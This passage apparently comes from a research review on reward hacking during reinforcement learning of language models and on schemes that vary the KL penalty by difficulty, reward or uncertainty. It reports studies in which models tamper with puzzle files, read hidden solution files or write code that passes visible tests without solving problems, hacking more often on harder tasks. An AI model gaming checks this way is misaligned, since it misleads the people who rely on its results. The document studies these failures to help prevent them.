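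Li and colleagues studied this effect with a tiny transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their checker also accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. Afterwards, the share was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all the problems shared one, averaged over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. At the next higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

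Under simplifying assumptions, including an equal pass rate on every prompt, their analysis predicts that training amplifies a hack when the share of prompts on which it works exceeds the pass rate. A hack that works on 30% of prompts would grow in a training set with a pass rate of 20% and shrink in one with a pass rate of 50%. Harder training sets can therefore amplify hacks that work on a smaller share of prompts. The rule covers one of several effects of similar size, so it is only a guide to the direction of change.

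If a hack works on every prompt and the hack rate is again 1%, the advantage formula gives 0.79 at a solve rate of 20% and 0.50 at 49%. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with tests that it could bypass. The model learned to hack in 60% of runs on an easier training set and 100% of runs on a harder one, and hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set.

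The training reward doesn't reveal such a change, because it depends only on the total p + h. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the share of responses that pass the check can rise while hacks make up a growing share of the passing responses.

### Finished models on harder tasks

Most of the direct evidence on task difficulty comes from models that have already finished training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a simulated file system containing planted shortcuts, including a file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. Software recorded whenever a model used one, so no person or other model had to judge its intentions.

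The researchers set five levels of difficulty for each of three games. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 moves. Each of five models played every version ten times, for 750 games in all. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

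With ten games per setting, the standard error of a single hack rate can reach 16 percentage points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any one rate. Harder games can also last longer, which gives a model more time to come across the shortcuts. Extra time is unlikely to explain the Wordle results, because the harder versions allowed fewer guesses and file operations didn't count as turns. But the Wordle prompt didn't forbid looking at other files, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may sometimes open one out of curiosity.

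*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same method to 89 coding and command-line tasks with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference solution and the tests were in a folder with a notice not to explore it. In runs with a general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts, the five models on average hacked more on harder tasks. Difficulty was measured by the average time models took to solve a task. This is a less clean measure than the number of disks in a puzzle, because slow tasks give more opportunities to hack and a hack can change the time taken. Many first hacks were not a last resort, since half of them came in the first quarter of a run.

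*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on data pipelines, log analysis, program optimization and data reconstruction. Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. A typical successful honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard version. The table gives the percentage of evaluations with a hack for five of the models.

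| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate of reward hacking rose on harder tasks for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. For models that started near zero, the individual increases were too small to be statistically significant. A test on easy tasks can therefore miss a tendency to reward hack that appears on harder ones.

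Thaman states that the available exploits were the same in both versions. However, the hard versions also contained more decoys, which the paper elsewhere lists among the material that a model might misuse, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of task difficulty. Some of the increase could come from the extra decoys, and some from time pressure.

The benchmark also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The extra chances to hack in longer chains don't explain the jump, because a constant, independent risk at each step would produce a steady rise. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, which in every type of task is the first whose result the grader checks against data that the model can't see. Before that step, the model can check its own work. Each model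 completed only five chains of each length, so the pattern for any one model is uncertain, but the jump appeared in all four types of task.

If this explanation is right, the number of steps isn't the main cause. The model may hack more when it can't tell whether its honest work is good enough. Solve rate is an imperfect measure of this, because a model could solve two tasks equally often but be able to check its answer on only one of them.

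A finished model's habits carry over into any further training and set the initial hack rate. Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time on a prompt with a solve rate of 5%, and 1% of the time on a prompt with a solve rate of 90%. The total push towards hacking is proportional to h(1 − p − h), where h is the hack rate, p is the solve rate, and 1 − p − h is the advantage of a hack. This is 0.045 on the hard prompt and 0.0009 on the easy one, a ratio of 50, compared with a ratio of 10 for the advantages alone.

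*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few hacks in the data a model imitates before reinforcement learning can lead to frequent hacking afterward. The researchers used an arithmetic puzzle in which models combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also pass by tampering with the files that define or check the puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then added an earlier stage in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Only 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, but after reinforcement learning, two models that had not learned to hack before did so at peak rates of 80% to 90%. When the researchers repeated the procedure on one of these two models without the hacked examples, its hacking rate stayed near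 zero throughout.

### Harder exploits

The same study found less hacking on harder problems in a later experiment. Khalifa and colleagues gave coding problems to three models they had trained on the arithmetic puzzle. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short function-writing tasks, and from a harder LeetCode dataset. The models could see some of the tests, and a hack was code written to pass those tests without solving the problem. The table shows hacks as a percentage of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

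| Model after reinforcement learning | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 10 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the number of hacks per other passing solution fell from 0.61 on the easier problems to 0.16 on LeetCode. If the other passing solutions were equally common on both, successful hacks were just over a quarter as common on LeetCode. Honest solutions are presumably rarer on the harder problems, so successful hacks probably declined by more than that.

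The researchers suggest that the harder problems also made the hack harder to carry out. They didn't test this, and their measure leaves out attempted hacks that failed the visible tests, so it doesn't show whether models tried less often or failed more often. Another language model labelled the hacks, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels. The models had no reinforcement learning on either set of coding problems, so the result is evidence about how a learned habit carries over to new tasks. Training on LeetCode could still produce more hacking than training on HumanEval.

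Other experiments changed the exploit but kept the task the same. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location was stated in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models hacked in every game when the prompt gave the location, and never at the other levels.

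Thaman made exploits harder on the benchmark's realistic tasks by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and verifying intermediate steps. The hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Tasks with nearly the same success rate can therefore have very different hack rates, and a penalty based on success rate alone would be about the same for all of them.

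During training, a harder exploit may only delay hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a hint that it could exploit. In one version the model could use the hint directly, and in the others it needed one, two or three further steps. With the direct hint, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step needed to use the hint slowed this down, but the reward eventually approached the maximum in every version. A low hack rate early in training is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because the model may not have found the exploit yet.

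## Penalties set by difficulty or reward

Hacking can be concentrated on hard prompts or on high-scoring ones, so neither difficulty nor reward alone shows where a penalty should be strict. Several methods still use one of these signals to vary β. They were mostly designed to improve benchmark scores, not to protect against a flawed reward, and sometimes one method raises β where another lowers it.

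### Two effects of β in DPO

Most of these methods modify DPO, where β has two competing effects. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that the implicit reward gap is βh. The DPO loss pushes h upwards with a strength of

β · σ(−βh).

At the start of training h is zero and the strength is β/2, so doubling β doubles the strength. But with a larger β, the strength also falls faster as h grows. The strengths for β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 are equal when h is about 9 nats, and when h reaches 20 nats they are 0.012 and 0.004. If 73% of labels favour one response and the training data reflect that split, h eventually settles at 10 nats with β = 0.1 and at 5 nats with β = 0.2.

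A larger β therefore speeds up early learning from a pair but leaves the model closer to the reference policy at the end of training. Researchers who focus on the endpoint call a small β aggressive, while those who focus on the early gradient call it weak. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that β merely rescales gradients and that methods should instead adapt a separate margin for each pair. The claim about rescaling fits the start of training better than the end.

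### β-DPO and the problem with batches

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, began by comparing two versions of a human-labelled dialogue dataset. One kept the original pairs, and the other replaced each rejected response with one from a small language model, which made the two responses in a pair easier to tell apart. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate on the original pairs from 42% to 33%, but a larger β tended to help on the easier pairs. They concluded that β should be small when the two responses are close and large when they are easy to tell apart.

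The corresponding rule for a single pair is

β_i = β₀ [1 + α(M_i − M₀)],

where M_i is the pair's implicit reward gap in the model being trained, M₀ is a running average of these gaps, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α sets how strongly β responds. The penalty tightens as the gap rises. With α = 0.6, a pair with a gap one point above the average gets a β of 0.16, and a pair one point below gets 0.04. If the gap is more than 1.67 points below the average, β becomes negative and the loss rewards the model for preferring the rejected response.

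Wu and colleagues found that this version did badly and replaced M_i with the average gap in the batch. The table shows win rates in percent on mixtures of the two datasets.

| Share of easier pairs | Fixed β | β for each pair | β for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2 | 49.2 | 57.7 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 16.8 | 34.9 |

They attribute the failure of the per-pair rule to outliers, which received extreme values of β and then moved even further from the rest.

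Averaging over a batch avoids this but removes most of the adaptation. In a random batch of 64 pairs, the average gap varies only an eighth as much as the individual gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of one point and α is 0.6, β typically changes by about 7.5% from batch to batch. Close and clear pairs in the same batch also get the same β. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that this compromise suits neither kind of pair.

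β-DPO also filters each batch, keeping 80% of the pairs and favouring those with gaps near the average. On the original dialogue data, DPO with a fixed β of 0.1 had win rates of 26.2%, 42.8% and 51.5% for three model sizes. The adaptive β alone added 1.0, 0.7 and 3.7 points, and the full method added 4.0, 5.9 and 5.6. In a separate test, dropping the fifth of each batch with the largest gradients improved results markedly. Wu and colleagues suggest that these pairs, which had the smallest gaps, were especially likely to have flipped labels. If so, close pairs are a poor place to relax the penalty.

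The fixed β was probably not the best one for the mixed data, because it was the default of 0.1 and larger values had worked better on the easier pairs. Some of the gains are also unrelated to KL control. The batch rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference policy, from 53.7% to 54.9% when a separate reward model supplied the gaps, while the per-pair rule lowered it to 49.1%.

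### A weight for each pair

Rho's method, MADPO, adjusts the penalty in the same direction as β-DPO, but separately for each pair. A reward model first estimates the pair's reward gap g. Training then targets an implicit reward gap of c·g instead of g, which has the same effect as using a penalty coefficient of β/c. The multiplier c is above 1 when the size of the gap is below a threshold and below 1 when it is larger, so the effective penalty increases as the gap grows.

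In practice, MADPO leaves β alone and multiplies the pair's loss by

w = σ(c·g) / σ(g),

except that w is 1 when the reward model strongly disagrees with the label. Suppose c is 4 for a close pair. If the reward model favours the labelled winner by 0.5, the weight is 1.42. If it favours the other response by 0.5, the weight is 0.32. MADPO therefore does more than relax the penalty on close pairs. It also gives much less weight to those where the reward model disagrees with the label, and this could improve results by reducing the influence of wrong labels.

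Rho tested MADPO on summarization with a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing each method's base β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This is fairer than using a single default value, though MADPO had more settings to tune. With a language model as judge, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points against ordinary DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO.

Most of the gain came from amplifying the close pairs. A version that did only this had a net win rate of 80 to 83 points over the untrained model, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. A version that only dampened the clear pairs reached 48 to 52. The weight formula helps explain the difference. For a clear pair with g = 8 and c = 0.5, w is 0.98, so the loss hardly changes.

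### ε-DPO, step by step

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ε-DPO, a method that estimates whether a slightly different β would better separate the two responses in each pair. It does not set β from the size of the gap.

1. Calculate the preference logit z = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.
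2. Perturb β in both directions, to β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small constant.
3. Estimate the models that training with those two values would have produced. If f and f_ref are the scores that the current model and the reference policy give to each possible next token, the estimates use (1 + ε)f − εf_ref for the smaller β and (1 − ε)f + εf_ref for the larger one.
4. Recalculate z with both estimates. If z falls steadily from the smallest β to the largest, use the smaller β for this pair. If z rises steadily, use the larger one. Otherwise, leave β unchanged.
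5. Update the model, then make the average of the pairs' coefficients the starting β for the next batch.

Step 3 relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Dividing β by 1 + ε raises the ratio π\*/π_ref to the power 1 + ε, and the formula applies this token by token. DPO already computes both sets of scores for its loss, so the method needs no extra passes through either model. The estimate is accurate only if the current model is close to the optimum for its β. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why large values of ε did worse early in training.

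For small ε, the test in step 4 comes down to the sign of

h − (K_w − K_l),

where K_w and K_l are the sums of the per-token KL divergences from the reference policy along the two responses. If these sums are similar, ε-DPO loosens the penalty when the model favours the preferred response more than the reference policy did, and tightens it when the model favours it less. This fits what Lee and colleagues measured. Pairs for which the method would raise β had smaller implicit reward gaps on average than pairs for which it would lower β.

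This is the opposite of β-DPO's rule. Lee and colleagues argue that a larger β strengthens the gradient on confusing pairs, which helps the model learn them. The reliability rule derived from theory would also give a larger β to pairs with doubtful labels, but because the model should learn less from them.

The differences between pairs are also very small. If ε is 0.01, two pairs in the same batch can differ in β by only about 2%. The average can change much more over a whole run. If β is lowered for 70% of pairs and raised for 30%, the starting value falls by 0.4% per step, and to about a fifth of its original value after 400 steps. In the experiments, a larger ε made both the KL divergence and the benchmark score rise faster. Much of the benefit could therefore come from gradually lowering β for all pairs. A run that used the same average β for every pair could test this.

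On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40.3% with DPO to 46.4%, ahead of β-DPO's 43.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate rose from 26.8% to 35.6%. The scores for DPO and β-DPO came from earlier papers. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the gains were 4.1 points for Llama and 0.9 for Mistral.

Lee and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL divergence for a 2-billion-parameter model, using β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. ε-DPO also had a higher win rate at a given KL than TR-DPO, a method that periodically updates the reference policy. The judge was PairRM, a separate preference model that serves here as a rough substitute for true reward. Because the KL is averaged over prompts, the plot doesn't show whether ε-DPO reduced drift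 on the prompts where drift was harmful.

### Two feedback loops

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines a rule based on uncertainty with one based on KL. The fast loop in this method, DualLoop-DPO, sets

β = β_base (1 + λH),

where H is a measure of the entropy, or uncertainty, in the batch and λ is 4. A batch with H = 0.5 gets three times the base coefficient. The slow loop multiplies β_base by exp(η(KL − KL_target)/KL_target), where KL is a running average, η is 0.01 and the target is 0.04. The penalty tightens as either signal rises. The slow loop resembles the controller of Ziegler and colleagues and, like it, responds only to the average over prompts.

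DualLoop-DPO beat a fixed β of 0.2 in 86% of comparisons judged by two language models. Chai tried three fixed values, and 0.2 was the best but also the largest, so a higher one might have done better. The 86% is also hard to reconcile with how each method did against the untrained model. On a first set of 50 prompts, the fixed β beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO beat it about as often (87%) on the main set.

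The experiment was small, with about 300 training pairs and one random seed. In comparisons with β-DPO and ε-DPO, one judge preferred Chai's method about 91% of the time and the other judge preferred it 64% of the time. On a safety test, the method beat the untrained model in only 30.5% of comparisons, though the other DPO versions did worse. The entropy rule also assumes that uncertainty comes from what the model has yet to learn, not from noisy labels. If the labels are noisy, strengthening the early gradient on uncertain pairs could make the model fit the noise.

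### Accuracy and reward as signals

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the simplest signal is how often the model succeeds. FG-ExPO, the method that Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FG-ExPO*, propose for mathematical reasoning, modifies GRPO by setting

β_eff = β · (tanh(A) + 1) / 2,

where A is the average accuracy of all the responses in a batch. The multiplier rises from 0.5 at zero accuracy to 0.88 at 100%. Lin and colleagues reason that a model that fails most problems needs freedom to move away from the reference policy, whereas a successful one should preserve what it has learned.

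Each batch contains 256 questions with eight responses each, so chance differences between batches change β_eff by only about 2%. The rule mostly acts as a schedule for β_eff over training. With the base β of 0.02, β_eff would rise from 0.013 to 0.015 as accuracy improved from 30% to 60%. At any given step, questions the model always solves have the same coefficient as questions it never solves.

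FG-ExPO also changes how often each question appears. It keeps a running solve rate p for every question, updated with a weight of 0.9 on the old value and 0.1 on the new result, and samples questions in proportion to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.35²)).

A question with a solve rate of 50% has the highest weight, and one the model always or never solves still has 36% of that weight. All questions start at p = 0.5, so sampling becomes selective only gradually. After ten failed visits, a question still has 65% of the maximum weight.

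The ablation on an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that the sampling rule mattered more than the penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.02 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Adaptive β only | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Sampling rule only | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| Both | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The adaptive β added only 0.4 points once the sampling rule was in place. Used alone, it raised the average by 1.1 points, but all of that gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems. The average on the other five benchmarks fell by 0.7 points. In single attempts, the full method improved average accuracy by 1.2 points for this model and 0.5 for a smaller one.

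Lin and colleagues compared their rule only with a fixed β of 0.02, which is higher than any value the rule can produce. A constant multiplier of 0.7 would also have loosened the penalty throughout training. Without a run at a lower fixed β, the results can't show whether adapting β to accuracy helped.

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) set the penalty for each response. They trained a vision-language model to find the on-screen element that an instruction describes. A response could earn up to 1 point for its format and 1 point for choosing a location inside the correct element. The Adversarial KL Factor multiplies the penalty coefficient β by r/2, where r is the total reward and 2 is its maximum. The penalty coefficient increases with the reward because Kang and colleagues expected high-reward responses to be the most likely cause of overoptimization.

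Once the model has learned the format, the coefficient is β/2 for a wrong answer and β for a right one. The average coefficient over the responses to a prompt with solve rate p is β(1 + p)/2, which is 0.55β at a solve rate of 10% and 0.95β at 90%. The factor therefore loosens the penalty on hard prompts, as FG-ExPO does on hard batches, but its largest effect is to give right responses twice the coefficient of wrong responses to the same prompt.

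The comparison included several fixed values of β, with accuracy measured after 500 steps.

| β | Adversarial KL Factor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4 |
| 0 | No | 84.7 |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6 |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4 |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5 |

The factor beat the best fixed β by 1.8 points, but the last row makes it unclear how meaningful this gain is. With β at one millionth, even 100 nats of KL would add a penalty of at most 0.0001, so the run should have behaved almost exactly like the one with no penalty, yet its accuracy was 7.2 points lower. Kang and colleagues conclude that β was too small, but such a large difference between nearly identical objectives suggests that chance or some other instability can affect accuracy more than the factor does.

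The reason for tightening the penalty at high reward is more convincing for learned rewards. Shen and colleagues found reward hacking concentrated at high scores from a generative reward model, whereas in GuirlVG a high reward usually means that the model found the right element.

### KL targets and penalties for single prompts

Methods published in 2026 come close to setting a KL target for each prompt. *LoGRA* (2026) limits how far each training update moves the model, measured as KL divergence from the previous model instead of the reference policy. The limit applies to the whole update, not to each prompt. With a small constant limit, accuracy on MATH-500 late in training was 71.0%, compared with 70.3% without a limit and 63.4% with a limit ten times as large. A gradually shrinking limit did best, but the experiments used only two seeds, so the paper doesn't conclude that KL control was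 necessary.

A coefficient that varies by prompt can also arise from the choice of reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies a KL-penalized objective that rewards the model if at least one of k responses is correct. If p is the current solve rate, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. The objective therefore pushes on each prompt as if the ordinary reward had a penalty coefficient of

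β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1)).

For k = 8, the coefficient is 0.18β at a solve rate of 5%, β at about 26%, and 16β at 50%, and it grows without limit as the solve rate approaches 100%. It depends much more strongly on difficulty than in FG-ExPO, and it needs no separate rule for β. But the penalty is loosest on the hardest prompts, where the answers a flawed checker accepts are most likely to be wrong.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL, a penalty that compares the trained model with the reference policy only on correct responses to a prompt. If the model doubles the probability of every correct response, their relative frequencies don't change and the penalty is zero. An ordinary KL penalty would penalize this improvement. However, CoKL would also treat any hack that the checker accepts as a correct response,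 and would then favour keeping the hack's original share of accepted responses.

### Where the rules disagree

The table compares the main schemes. Its last column shows whether the researchers plotted a separate measure of quality against KL divergence, the basic test for overoptimization.

| Scheme | Signal | β as the signal rises | β is larger for | Fixed β in the comparison | Quality against KL |
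|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average implicit gap in the batch | Rises | Batches with clear pairs | 0.1 by default | No |
| MADPO | Reward-model gap for the pair | Rises, in effect | Clear pairs | Best of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | No |
| ε-DPO | Rise in preference logit at a smaller β | Falls | Close pairs | Published DPO scores; 0.01 to 0.5 in the KL test | Yes, judged by PairRM |
| DualLoop-DPO | Batch entropy and average KL | Rises | Uncertain batches | 0.2, best of three | No |
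| FG-ExPO | Batch accuracy | Rises | Batches with high solve rates | 0.02 only | No |
| Adversarial KL Factor | Reward of the response | Rises | High-reward responses | Best of 0, 0.0001 and 0.04 | No |

β-DPO and MADPO loosen the penalty on close pairs, while ε-DPO and DualLoop-DPO tighten it on close or uncertain ones. All four report gains over ordinary DPO. The two effects of β can explain part of this, since a larger β may help an uncertain pair early in a short run and a smaller one may help it later. The methods also differ in their filtering, loss weights and average β, so their gains are not evidence that each has found the right direction.

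FG-ExPO and the Adversarial KL Factor both apply a weaker penalty when few responses earn a reward, which could be the wrong choice if the checker has flaws. Suppose the checker accepts a shortcut on hard problems. Training reinforces the shortcut most strongly when few responses earn a reward, which is also when the penalty is weak. If the shortcut spreads, measured accuracy rises and the penalty gets stronger, but the policy has already learned to hack.

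Better benchmark accuracy does not show that a scheme reduces overoptimization. A model held too close to its reference policy will improve when the penalty loosens, even if it starts to exploit the reward on a few prompts. To detect this, researchers would have to track proxy and true reward at the same KL divergence, separately for easy and hard prompts. The mathematics benchmarks in FG-ExPO test whether the model learned more mathematics. They are especially uninformative about whether the penalty protected it from a bad reward, because training and testing use almost the same measure of success.

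### The case for one β

With a single β, there is only one setting to tune. MADPO adds four more and needs a reward model, and DualLoop-DPO adds a KL target, two gains, a smoothing constant and limits on β. Tuning β itself might be a better use of the time these settings take. In GuirlVG, lowering the fixed β from 0.04 to 0.0001 improved accuracy by 2.2 points, more than adding the Adversarial KL Factor afterwards did.

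A uniform β also doesn't rely on an estimate that could be wrong. A small reward gap may mean two responses are equally good or the label is wrong, and a low solve rate may mean a problem is hard or the checker rejects correct answers. These cases need different penalties, but difficulty alone can't distinguish them. If the reward model already shrinks its scores to reflect its uncertainty, a uniform β is the right choice in theory.

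Many reasoning runs have no KL penalty to vary. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without one because the reference policy wouldn't fit in the memory of the two available GPUs. *AGPO* (2026) compared β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that zero gave the best single-attempt accuracy on all five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 30.1% with β at zero, 29.2% at 0.0005 and 28.5% at 0.001. But performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

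Such runs still limit how far the model moves in one update, but not uniformly. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that PPO's clipping is equivalent to a KL coefficient that varies from sample to sample and that no single value can reproduce. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), a penalty scaled by the size of each advantage outperformed an unscaled one in all six experiments. There is thus better evidence for varying the limit on individual updates than for varying the penalty on total drift. Removing all restraint can also fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error increased during training on a sparse-reward task when the researchers removed a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the samples.

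The success of reasoning runs with β = 0 supports a uniform penalty mainly where a program can check the answers accurately. It provides little evidence about creative writing or advice, where the reward is learned and its reliability varies more. A large uniform β isn't necessarily safe there either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained models with DPO at three values of β and concluded that more conservative DPO training amplified reward hacking during later online training.

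## Penalties set by how far the reward can be trusted

The alternative to setting the penalty by difficulty or reward is to estimate the reward's uncertainty and strengthen the penalty where that uncertainty is high.

### A constraint weighted by variance

Reward models can disagree even when trained in the same way. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring heads on the same preference data with the same settings. On the preferred responses in four standard test sets, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. Some of this variance could be harmless, since one head may score all responses to a prompt higher than another does by the same amount, but the heads also disagreed substantially about the gap between the preferred and the rejected response.

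The method treats the estimated reward as the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²(x, y). It maximizes the estimated reward subject to

E[σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and the trained model's responses. Without σ², this would be an ordinary cap on the average KL divergence. With it, drift uses up more of the allowance where the reward is uncertain. If all the responses to a prompt have the same variance, the prompt gets its own penalty coefficient, βσ²(x). A prompt with an error variance of 4 then has four times the coefficient of a prompt with a variance of 1. Unlike the reliability rule, this ignores how much the true rewards vary.

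When the variance differs between responses to the same prompt, the weighted term no longer measures distance. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with variances of 1 and 4. Raising the probability of the lower-variance response to 60% makes the term −0.25, so the constraint favors this change even if both responses have the same estimated reward. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/(βσ²)), where r̂ is the estimated reward, but this formula is exact only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance.

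Banerjee and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version that limits squared changes in probability instead of log-ratios, the weighted method is no more likely than the unweighted one to end up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose two prompts each have a good and a bad response whose true rewards differ by one point, and the estimates of these gaps have standard deviations of 1 and 4. The unweighted method shifts probability in proportion to each estimated gap, so most of the noise comes from the second prompt, and the model ends up worse than the reference policy 31% of the time. The weighted method divides each shift by the variance of its estimate, which lowers this to 15%.

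The guarantee is only relative. It doesn't cap the risk at any particular level or ensure a higher average reward. It also assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, which excludes a reward model that consistently overrates long answers.

For each of seven combinations of language model and reward, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 models with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. The table shows, for four of these combinations, how often the trained model had a lower true reward than the reference policy.

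| Language model | Source of the reward | Ordinary PPO | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten scoring heads | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |

The average true reward was statistically the same with both methods in all seven combinations. The weighted penalty made bad runs less common by reducing the variation between runs, but it didn't make the typical run better.

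The GPT-2 experiment is the most informative, because a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. The KL coefficient was 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the weighted version, which multiplied it by the variance. If the variance averaged about 4, as on the test sets, both penalties had about the same overall strength and differed mainly in how they were spread. In the other six combinations, a language model gave each text an interval of plausible scores. Training used a random score from the interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged zero, as the theory assumes, so these runs can't show what happens when a reward model is consistently wrong.

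A further test narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the reward's uncertainty more uniform. The ratio of run-to-run variance under ordinary PPO to that under the weighted method fell from 4.5 to 1.8. This smaller advantage is expected, because a variance-weighted penalty becomes uniform when uncertainty is the same everywhere.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Using disagreement between reward models to limit overoptimization is an older idea. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a multiple of the variance. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

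With PPO, these conservative scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. In the experiments with noisy labels, adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly. The conservative scores therefore replaced most of the KL penalty, though the coefficient was still the same for every prompt.

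An ensemble's weakness is that its members can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance between members reflects only the individual errors, so it is about 0.25. But the error in the average of five scores has a variance of 1.05, about four times as much. Adding members would average out the individual errors but would not reduce the shared one.

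Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they have the same labels and the same pretrained model. If labelers preferred confident answers even when those answers were wrong, every member will have learned that preference. If the training data contained no responses of a certain kind, the members may all extrapolate in the same direction. The ten heads in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments have even more in common, because they all use a single frozen network.

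### Staying close to the reward model's data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that ensembles of four reward models did not solve the problem. They argue that the members can all overrate the same unfamiliar responses, and that training produces more such responses as it continues. Their alternative looks for unfamiliar responses directly:

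1. While training the reward model, also train it to predict each next token of the responses in its own training data.
2. During reinforcement learning, use these predictions to check every token the language model writes. A token with a predicted probability below about one in 10,000 counts as unsupported.
3. Assign a fixed low value to unsupported tokens, so that PPO learns to avoid them, and leave the rewards for other tokens unchanged.

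The model can then move far from the reference policy on a prompt if the reward model's data contain responses like those the model is moving towards.

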